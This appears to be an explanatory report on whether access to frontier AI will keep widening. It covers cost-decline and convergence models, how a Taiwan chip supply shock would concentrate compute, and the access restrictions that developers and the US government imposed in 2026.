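# AI safety and governance strategy if access to frontier AI narrows

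## What access to frontier AI means, and why it was expected to widen

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them, and access means the ability to use them. Many plans for making AI safe assume, usually implicitly, that each year more people, firms and states will be able to use the best systems, and that these systems will keep improving. Theory and a good deal of price data support this forecast, but it depends on conditions that could fail, most obviously a steady supply of AI chips.

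Compute is the computing power that AI models need, supplied by specialised chips. Training uses compute to build a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model performs well. Inference uses compute to run the finished model on tasks such as answering a question or fixing a program. A developer pays for training up front, but inference takes compute every time anyone uses the model. Anyone with both the weights and enough compute can run the model, but neither is enough alone.

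### Three levels of access

A start-up that rents chips by the hour from a cloud company and trains its own model on them has access at the level of compute. This is the most independent kind of access, since the start-up needs no other developer's model, but it is also the hardest to get at the frontier. Only a few organisations have frontier compute, meaning a concentration of chips, controlled by one owner or user, that is large enough to train a frontier model or serve one to a wide public.

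A hobbyist who downloads a model and runs it on a gaming PC has access at the level of weights. The developer cannot take that copy back or add safeguards to it later. Models whose weights anyone may download are called open-weight models. The best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

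Most people have neither chips nor weights and get access to AI as a service. They type a question into a chatbot, and a model running in a data centre sends back an answer. Businesses also buy this kind of access, usually by connecting their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Because the developer keeps the weights, it sets the price and the safeguards and decides whether a customer may keep using the model. This makes access as a service the easiest kind to withdraw.

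Access to frontier AI narrows when fewer people, firms or states can use it, or when the same number can each use less of it. AI use was still spreading in the autumn of 2026. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily use had more than doubled. That figure covers users of any AI model, not just frontier models.

### How falling costs spread capability

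*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account of why capability spreads. A developer invests a sum i in training a model. The function f_h, which depends on the price and speed of chips, converts that money into computing operations. The function f_a, which depends on how good the algorithms are, converts those operations into performance, so performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both conversions improve over time. Training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

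A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum of money also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. People who expect AI to be an equaliser tend to forget the performance effect, which helps the richest developer as well as everyone else.

The paper illustrates this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". To use invented figures, suppose they can spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million respectively, that X would cost $1 billion today, and that costs fall tenfold in each period. After one period, X costs $100 million and the large investor trains it. After two periods the company can train it too, and after three the individual can. But the investor is still far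 ahead, because by then its $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion when X was first trained.

Heim and Pilz stress in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that a capability spreads even if its first developer shares nothing, because others eventually train their own models that have it. They call the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and everyone else's reproduction of it the "critical period". If the capability is dangerous, governments have that long to test it and build defences.

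Pilz and colleagues go on to relax the example's simplifying assumptions. The example holds each actor's spending constant, but the leaders have sharply increased theirs. The computing to train GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and the figure for GPT-4 was reportedly up to $100 million by 2023. The example also assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, although leading developers have become reluctant to publish theirs. Relaxing either assumption increases the leader's advantage. A ceiling on useful performance reduces it, because once the leader reaches that ceiling, further savings help only those behind.

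The example also assumes that each actor uses only models it trained itself. In practice, people with very little compute get the leaders' capabilities almost immediately, because the leaders sell them as a service or publish the weights. Most access in recent years has therefore come from developers' decisions to sell or publish, and cheap training widens access only in the longer run. A developer that sells access as a service can withdraw it as soon as it decides to.

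### What has happened to prices

Pilz and colleagues wrote mainly about the cost of training. For people who use finished models, the price of running them (inference) matters more. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a report for Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of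 more than 700-fold.

Prices fell much faster in that example than they do on average. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors and better technology bring the price down. The rate of decline also varies by subject. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reported that costs on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in mid-2026.

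Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, for the models that offered the best performance for their price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale rather than the cheapest adequate one, and it measures the price of tokens, the small chunks of text by which developers bill. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens, and Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task.

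These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only a few of the models in Epoch's estimate and cannot be used to test it, as Zhu acknowledges. The lowest price for a given capability is the better measure of who can reach it, and both Epoch and *The Price of Progress* find that this price has fallen very fast. A business that must stay with one supplier, or that buys long and complicated jobs, may have saved much less.

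### Cheaper at a fixed level, dearer at the frontier

These price declines don't apply to the newest capability. *The Price of Progress* shows that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while in the same data the price of running frontier models on the same kinds of benchmark rose by a factor of three to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rise to bigger models and longer reasoning, which is the text a model generates for itself before it answers. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a puzzle-based test.

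The leading developers' own spending has grown too. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money pays for serving more customers and running more experiments, so it is weaker evidence about the cost of any single model.

In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay, Leicht argued that falling costs make existing AI capabilities cheaper, but not necessarily the newest models. Leicht's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which the company had made available only to selected partners. Falling costs mean that Mythos-level capabilities might be very cheap a year later, Leicht wrote, but "they don't mean that Mythos 2 will be cheaper than Mythos". Leicht was responding to a common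 belief that AI would soon be so abundant that the future would belong to whoever used it best.

Whether a user needs the newest model depends on the use. A clinic can transcribe its notes with last year's model. A bank may need this year's model to defend its network against attackers who have it, and a researcher needs it to study what it might do wrong. Access to last year's capabilities can widen without access to the newest ones widening too, and price data at a fixed score will not show the difference.

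### The case for convergence

Pilz and colleagues left open how long the leaders can keep their advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this advantage eventually shrinks to very little, even if the leaders' spending grows exponentially and everyone else's stays flat. This is the strongest formal argument that access to high-performing AI will become widespread.

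They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training and never more, with a leader who starts from the same $1,000 and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text, so that lower is better. Loss depends on training compute C according to a scaling law, a regularity that researchers have fitted to many training runs:

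L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. The argument depends on the assumption of diminishing returns, which follows from the small exponent. Ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by only about 30%.

Both developers benefit from progress that neither has to pay for. Hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, so the meek developer's $1,000 goes about 3.9 times as far every year. For the leader, whose budget is growing as well, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If C₀ is the compute that both start with, the gap between them after t years is:

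gap(t) = 1070 × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

The gap first widens as the leader pulls away, then narrows because the leader is already near the floor while the meek developer is still descending towards it. With the paper's values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. The timing depends on the scaling law used. Under an older one with a smaller exponent, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

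The gap closes sooner for someone who only wants to run a model. The paper assumes that a fixed budget per token buys a model nine times larger each year, until the user can afford the best model and the gap is zero. The evidence for this is limited. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best models overall. When Gundlach and colleagues instead compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the data were inconclusive, though the gap looked constant or growing.

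The paper acknowledges two ways its argument might fail. First, it describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which limits how much they can learn. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and training on model-generated data can both teach skills that are not in the text, and frontier developers now rely heavily on both. Second, in direct competition, as between an attacker and a defender, a very small difference in performance can decide who wins. A further difficulty, from Pilz and colleagues, is that the meek developer receives the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms only if somebody publishes them or others rediscover them quickly.

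Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period before the gap closes, when large developers' models are far ahead of those available to everyone. During this period, regulators can aim their rules at a few organisations, and trusted developers can gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures before such models are widespread. They add that small groups can also use the window to accumulate power and influence. In their model, the window closes by itself. After that, limits on large training runs would no longer keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach, and regulators would need to monitor far more or regulate other things, such as data and algorithms.

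### Two premises, and three ways for access to narrow

Plans that build on this work usually take over two premises from it: that access keeps widening, and that capability never stalls or falls back. Pilz and colleagues model the improvement as an inequality in which a given investment buys more performance in each period than in the one before. *Meek Models* uses growth rates above one for hardware and algorithms. These are fair descriptions of the past decade, but they are still assumptions, and in both models compute gets cheaper every year.

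Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the growth of training slows or stops after five years, and the gap in their model hardly changed. The paper doesn't report a result for a reversal, but its equations allow a rough inference about one. If the price of compute jumped tenfold and progress then resumed at the old rate, the meek developer would need about 20 months to get back to where it was, or a little over two years if only algorithms kept improving. So a price rise alone would delay convergence rather than end it. The greater threat to the argument is that small buyers might be unable to get chips at any price, or that the leaders might keep their algorithms and models to themselves.

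One premise can also fail without the other. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use narrows access while capability continues to rise. A chip shortage might hold capability at today's level while leaving today's services open to everyone.

Access can narrow through scarcity, developers' decisions or government action. The most extreme form of scarcity would be a supply shock, meaning a sudden, large and lasting cut in the production or delivery of AI chips. There has been no shock large enough to leave frontier compute with a few states and firms. But milder scarcity already affects who gets served because, as Leicht points out, serving another customer of an AI model takes up chips in a way that serving another customer of ordinary software does not. Developers and governments both restricted access during 2026. Developers may restrict a release because they fear misuse or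 distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Governments may want to see new models first or want domestic firms to get preference, and Leicht expects the United States to use its control over access as leverage in unrelated negotiations.

These causes affect different kinds of access. A developer can close its service and stop publishing weights, but it cannot take back models that people have already downloaded or control chips that others own. A supply shock would not affect the downloaded models, but it would take away the means of running them at scale. The causes can also reinforce one another. A developer short of chips has to choose which customers to serve, and a government that sees this has a reason to seek influence over the choice.

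## How a chip supply shock would cut and concentrate compute

Making an AI chip requires an advanced processor, very fast memory, a way to join the two, and machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon. Each comes from one company or a handful, and most of the processors are made in Taiwan. A war, a blockade or the loss of one supplier could cut the flow of new chips within weeks, and replacement factories would take years to build. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so access would depend much more on who owns them.

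### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia, AMD and other designers of AI chips rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their logic dies, the parts of the chips that do the calculating. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90%. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC, but neither could take over its orders at short notice.

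A chip factory, or fab, needs clean rooms because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip, and these rooms take years to build. In April, TSMC (2026) told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said that a new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years to go from development to high volume. Customers therefore book far ahead. They have already reserved all of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, through 2028, and all the output of an Arizona fab that TSMC had not begun to build when CNAS was writing.

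The logic die is of little use without memory that can feed it data quickly enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated booms and busts have left three main ones: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Together they control well over 90% of the DRAM market, according to Tom's Hardware. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so making more HBM leaves less memory for other products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that new factories for conventional memory would not open until 2027 or 2028.

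Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chips in 2023, and TSMC has expanded it considerably since, which suggests that packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer production. But it can also quickly run short again. CNAS cited a description of CoWoS as "tight but easing", but in July Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Wei also welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

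All the leading fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) points out that TSMC also depends on a handful of mostly Japanese suppliers for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing, and for other special chemicals. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. Anyone trying to replace TSMC's output would have to wait for the same EUV machines.

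### The shortage of 2026

Even without a shock, the supply of chips had become the tightest limit on compute by the spring of 2026, according to CNAS. In the two previous years, AI companies had mostly struggled to find enough electricity for their data centres. CNAS traces the chip shortage largely to manufacturers' caution. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT. They were wary because customers had ordered more chips than they needed during the pandemic, to make sure of getting some, and manufacturers were left with idle capacity when the rush ended.

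By November 2025, Wei estimated that demand for TSMC's advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC was running its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, near or above their planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025.

The shortage had not ended by late 2026. TSMC raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and by October it had nearly 20 fabs in progress around the world. It also expected to more than double its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the company's October call. But customers kept raising their orders. Wei said that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*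 (郑, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The memory shortage may last longer. Samsung warned in April of significant shortages through at least 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said they could last until 2030. In August, it-daily's *Memory Supply Tightens* relayed a report from unnamed industry sources that the three memory makers had committed all their DRAM and HBM capacity for 2027.

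TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to be about 44% higher than in 2025, so supply was growing fast and demand was growing faster. The resulting shortage is not a supply shock, but it leaves the industry with almost no spare capacity to absorb one.

### What could cut the supply

China might be able to disrupt Taiwan's chip industry without attacking the island. Collins and Erickson imagine a quarantine in which China holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan and orders ships and aircraft to stop for inspection at Chinese ports and airports before continuing there. Insurers warn shippers away, and most air cargo services stop flying. Beijing can tighten or loosen the quarantine as it likes, and the United States has to decide whether to fire first.

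In Collins and Erickson's story, China promises TSMC's customers and suppliers safe passage, waits for the company's market value to fall by more than half, and then offers to buy a 51% stake. They consider this outcome unlikely. If it did happen, Taiwan might still export chips in large numbers, but Beijing would have a say in who received them. Access could then narrow with little loss of production.

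A full blockade or a war would cut off the supply of chips themselves. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated how much each would reduce economic output in its first year.

| Scenario | World GDP | US GDP | China's GDP | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China over Taiwan | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | US–China trade stops, China halts its own chip exports, fighting disrupts ports across East Asia |
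| Blockade of Taiwan | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | The world loses Taiwan's chips, and the US and China put 50% tariffs on each other |
| Rising tensions | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | A small shock to Taiwan's trade, 25% tariffs between the US and China |

The economists estimate that a war would cost about $10.6 trillion. South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP and Japan 14.7%. They assumed a 40% loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars. They consider rising tensions the most likely of their scenarios and assign low probabilities to war and to a total blockade.

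The estimates for war and blockade depend heavily on assumptions about chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries that use chips cut output in line with their chip supply, because a car or phone missing one chip is unfinished. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its capacity for less advanced ones, on 2024 figures. In the blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics therefore falls by about 60%. Stockpiles would reduce the losses, but the lack of other suppliers for some chips would increase them. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

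Bloomberg Economics assumes for simplicity that both scenarios last a year. It considers a war of a few months plausible and expects that a blockade would end well within a year. It also warns that the model may understate the American loss, because US markets and investment depend so much on optimism about AI.

These figures are a poor guide to the loss of compute, because GDP covers the whole economy and the 62% refers to a broader class of chips than CNAS's 90%. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) say in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan produces virtually all of the advanced chips used for AI. A 5% fall in world output could therefore come with a far larger fall in AI chip deliveries.

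Losing a key input could also stop production, even if no one targeted Taiwan. Fabs need helium and hydrogen, and Taiwan imports liquefied natural gas to generate electricity. When a crisis in the Middle East threatened these supplies in the spring of 2026, TSMC told investors in mid-April that it had several suppliers of gases and safety stocks, and that Taiwan's government had secured enough natural gas through at least May. The company's sales kept growing, so the precautions evidently worked for a time, but the assurance about natural gas covered only about six weeks.

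Losing an input disrupts chip production sooner if fabs use it up. A fab that ran out of photoresist would have to stop, but if ASML stopped delivering machines, existing fabs could presumably continue for some time while new ones stood unfinished.

### How long recovery could take

Recovery depends most on whether the fabs survive. Bloomberg Economics expects that recovery from a blockade could begin as soon as ships could move, though exports might take months to restart if the fabs had stood idle for lack of materials.

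If the fabs were destroyed, recovery would take much longer, with published estimates ranging from about 20 months to 15 years. The shortest estimate is of the time other manufacturers would need to catch up with TSMC. The longest, from 2022, is that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Both forecasts can be checked against TSMC's own construction times, which suggest that a fab started the day after the disaster would reach full production in three to five years. Recovery in 20 months would have to come from fabs that already exist or are nearly ready, and it is hard to see how these could match both TSMC's volume and its technology. For recovery to take fifteen years, the disaster would have to do more than destroy buildings. For example, TSMC might also lose its engineers while the trade in machines and chemicals broke down. The fifteen-year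 forecast was also made before TSMC's first Arizona fab began production.

If the fabs were gone but the Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still working, a reasonable guess is that chip supply would partly recover within two years and more fully after three to five. It could easily take longer, since countries would all be ordering the same machines at once.

### Why the stock would barely shrink

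Losing new chips is very different from losing the installed stock, the AI chips already at work in data centres. Suppose the stock is 100 units and owners retire a tenth of it each year. To triple the stock in a year, they must add 210 units (100 − 10 + 210 = 300). OpenAI's computing fleet, measured by the power it draws, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, according to company disclosures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

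Suppose a shock cuts additions by 90%, to 21 units a year. After one year the stock is 100 − 10 + 21 = 111, and after two it is about 121. Without the shock it would have been 300 and then 900. If no new chips arrived at all, the stock would fall only to 90 and then to 81.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock as planned | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Additions cut by 90% | 100 | 111 | 121 |
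| No additions | 100 | 90 | 81 |

A smaller cut would still leave owners far short of their plans. If additions fell by only 62%, Bloomberg Economics' figure for cutting-edge logic, the stock would reach about 170 after one year and 233 after two, barely a quarter of what owners had planned for the second year. Owners could also keep old chips for longer. Meta has already said it will extend the life of some older data centres because it cannot buy servers fast enough. If owners retired only a twentieth of their chips each year, a stock with no additions would fall to 95 after one year and about 90 after two.

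In this example, the world could run today's AI services for years after the shock, but companies could not keep commitments that depend on future chips. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and memory makers have reportedly sold output that they won't produce until 2027. A company that planned to serve three times as many customers, or to give each of them three times as much computing, could not do so. The example doesn't show whether AI would keep improving with a stock of this size.

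A shock would also largely freeze the distribution of compute. Normally, a newcomer can order chips and own a large share of the world's stock within a few years, because most of the stock is new. If almost no chips were being added, the main way to get more compute would be to take it from someone who already has it.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a common unit, converting other chips by their rated speed. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American owners, and their share had been falling.

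The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling may be significant but doubts that it reaches the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. The figures also don't show where the chips are. American companies often build data centres in other countries, whose governments might take an interest in them during a shortage.

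Many of the companies that build frontier models own almost none of these chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch's newest estimates of use, published in September 2026, are for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
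| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents almost all |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents almost all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Owns most |

The middle estimates for these five developers add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's compute, the world has about 20 million, and the five developers use roughly 30% of it. Google owns more than three times as much compute as its own AI laboratory uses, by the same rough estimate. Epoch AI notes that the large owners also rent chips to other customers and use chips to select which advertisements and posts to show and to run AI features in search.

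A chip supply shock would give those who own chips an advantage over those who rent them. Owners could move their chips from advertising to AI research, and when a renter's contract ended, they could raise the price or keep the chips for themselves. Owning matters much less when chips are plentiful, because a renter who loses one supplier can find another.

Anthropic is in an especially awkward position because it rents compute from Google, whose own laboratory competes with it. Google might well renew, since it also gains from Anthropic's success as a customer, but the decision would be Google's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

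### Who would be cut first

The 2026 shortage gives some evidence of how suppliers ration chips. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for extra capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. Google could not raise production enough to meet its 2026 targets because it had not secured enough capacity in time, and analysts cut their forecast for its chips from four million to three million. These companies are among TSMC's largest customers, but their size and money were not enough to get them more capacity than they had booked. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia and other designers were still short.

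TSMC says it does not "play favorites" among its customers, but CNAS reports that the company has reserved capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Both accounts could be true if TSMC honours old relationships and existing bookings instead of selling to the highest bidder. Newcomers would then struggle to get capacity in a supply shock, however much they could pay.

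The shortage and high price of memory have already hurt makers of cheaper products. Industry analysts expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11% as a result. Chinese buyers were also in a weak position. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix in late 2025 to lobby for memory. When uncertainty over regulation held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to a newer chip that OpenAI, Google and other American firms had ordered.

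Scarcity then reached people who rent chips or use AI as a service. Rental prices normally fall as a chip ages, but in spring 2026 the H100, a 2023 chip, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. An index of prices for a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, rose about 15% between January and mid-March. Anthropic tightened its limits for free users and for subscribers at busy times of day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late 2025 that a lack of compute had forced the company to limit use of its products and hold back new features and models.

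This suggests a rough order in which a real shock would affect different groups. Makers of phones and PCs would lose chips early, along with foreign buyers whose orders depend on an export licence. Start-ups and academics who rent computing power by the hour would face higher prices at once. People on free or cheap plans would meet stricter limits, probably before large business customers did. Developers with long rental contracts would be protected until their contracts expired, and companies that own their chips would be the last to run short of computing power.

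Governments could change this order. In 2021, a shortage of chips worth a few dollars each left unfinished cars on production lines and cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion. A government that faced similar losses, or needed chips for its armed forces, might require the remaining fabs to serve other industries before AI. It might also take data centre time for its own use. Suppliers' behaviour in 2026 doesn't show how they would respond to such demands.

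### Why the United States might not come out ahead

Although the United States holds much of the existing stock of AI chips, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that a shock could erase its lead in AI, because that lead depends on chips from Taiwan. China already has to manage with far fewer of these chips. American export controls have pushed it towards domestic suppliers, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as its main source of new AI compute. The United States would lose most of its planned growth in compute, while China would lose much less.

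TSMC's factories in Arizona do not yet free the United States from relying on Taiwan for advanced chips. TSMC makes 4-nanometre chips there, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that they still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, and that the United States was unlikely to be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, including packaging plants. Its second factory there should begin making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to AlphaSense. Until then, no TSMC factory in the United States would make chips as advanced as the latest from Nvidia and Google.

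In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, the chip shortage also hits manufacturers outside China harder than those in China, even though China's economy as a whole suffers more than America's. Production of advanced electronics falls by 75% outside China, while Chinese manufacturers face a 30% shortfall in chips because China keeps its own output at home.

Still, China starts far behind. If the five American companies' stock stayed at 71% of today's total and Chinese companies doubled their 5% every year, the Chinese companies would need almost four years to catch up. That pace would be hard to sustain without foreign lithography machines and memory. China would probably gain little by seizing TSMC. Mark Liu, then the company's chair, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable, and the factories would still need supplies from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

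So a disruption of several years could remove the American lead in compute, though a few months would leave it largely intact. The United States has the most to lose from a disruption in the next few years, before the Arizona plants can make and package the newest chips in large quantities. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that Chinese leaders could see this vulnerability as a reason to act sooner.

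## How access was restricted in 2026

Developers and governments restricted access to frontier AI several times in 2026 without any supply shock. In April, Anthropic limited one model to selected partners. By mid-June, a US government order had led to all users worldwide losing access to a model that had been on general sale. Most regained access within three weeks, but developers still offer the strongest capabilities in cybersecurity and biology only to organisations they have vetted.

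### Leicht's three causes

Leicht wrote *Cut Off* in May, after the first of these restrictions, and attributed the narrowing of access to security concerns, scarce compute and US government involvement. The security concerns include the copying of models as well as their misuse. Developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, reportedly owe part of their success to distillation, which requires largely unrestricted use of a rival's API. A company whose model can be copied within six months will struggle to earn back its research spending. Leicht therefore expected developers to check customers' identities more strictly and to give new customers less access by default.

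In Leicht's account, the three causes reinforce each other. A developer holds back a model for safety reasons, and officials like the arrangement and make it a general rule. Once they have a formal role, they can use it for other purposes. An intelligence agency, for instance, might want to know which software flaws a new model can find, to exploit them before anyone fixes them. Scarce compute also removes some of the commercial pressure to widen access, because a developer that can't serve its existing customers loses little by turning new ones away.

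Leicht also predicted that, from then on, each new model would go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders (mostly American firms), and then to companies that could pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it a few months after its development, mostly through chatbots and other products with limits on use. They would get unrestricted access only once the next generation was going through the same stages.

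### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cyber models

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix their software first.

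Anthropic made this decision itself and needed no legal basis for it, since a company may choose whom to sell to. Nobody lost a service they already had, but firms outside the group, including competitors of the chosen partners, had to defend themselves without the best tool available.

The White House soon told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to add about 70 organisations to the list, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relayed a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous official. The official cited both security and compute. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About a month later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, about twice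 as many as the White House had reportedly opposed. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government in the meantime, but neither side has explained what changed.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April but restricted access to a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 7 May it began a limited preview of that version for defenders of critical infrastructure, which it described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). When it launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, it again gave access only to defenders it trusted. Here too, the developer chose to restrict access without a legal order requiring it.

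### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for new models. The agencies were to design classified tests of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

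A developer that chose to take part could give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models. It also aimed to widen access for some users by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

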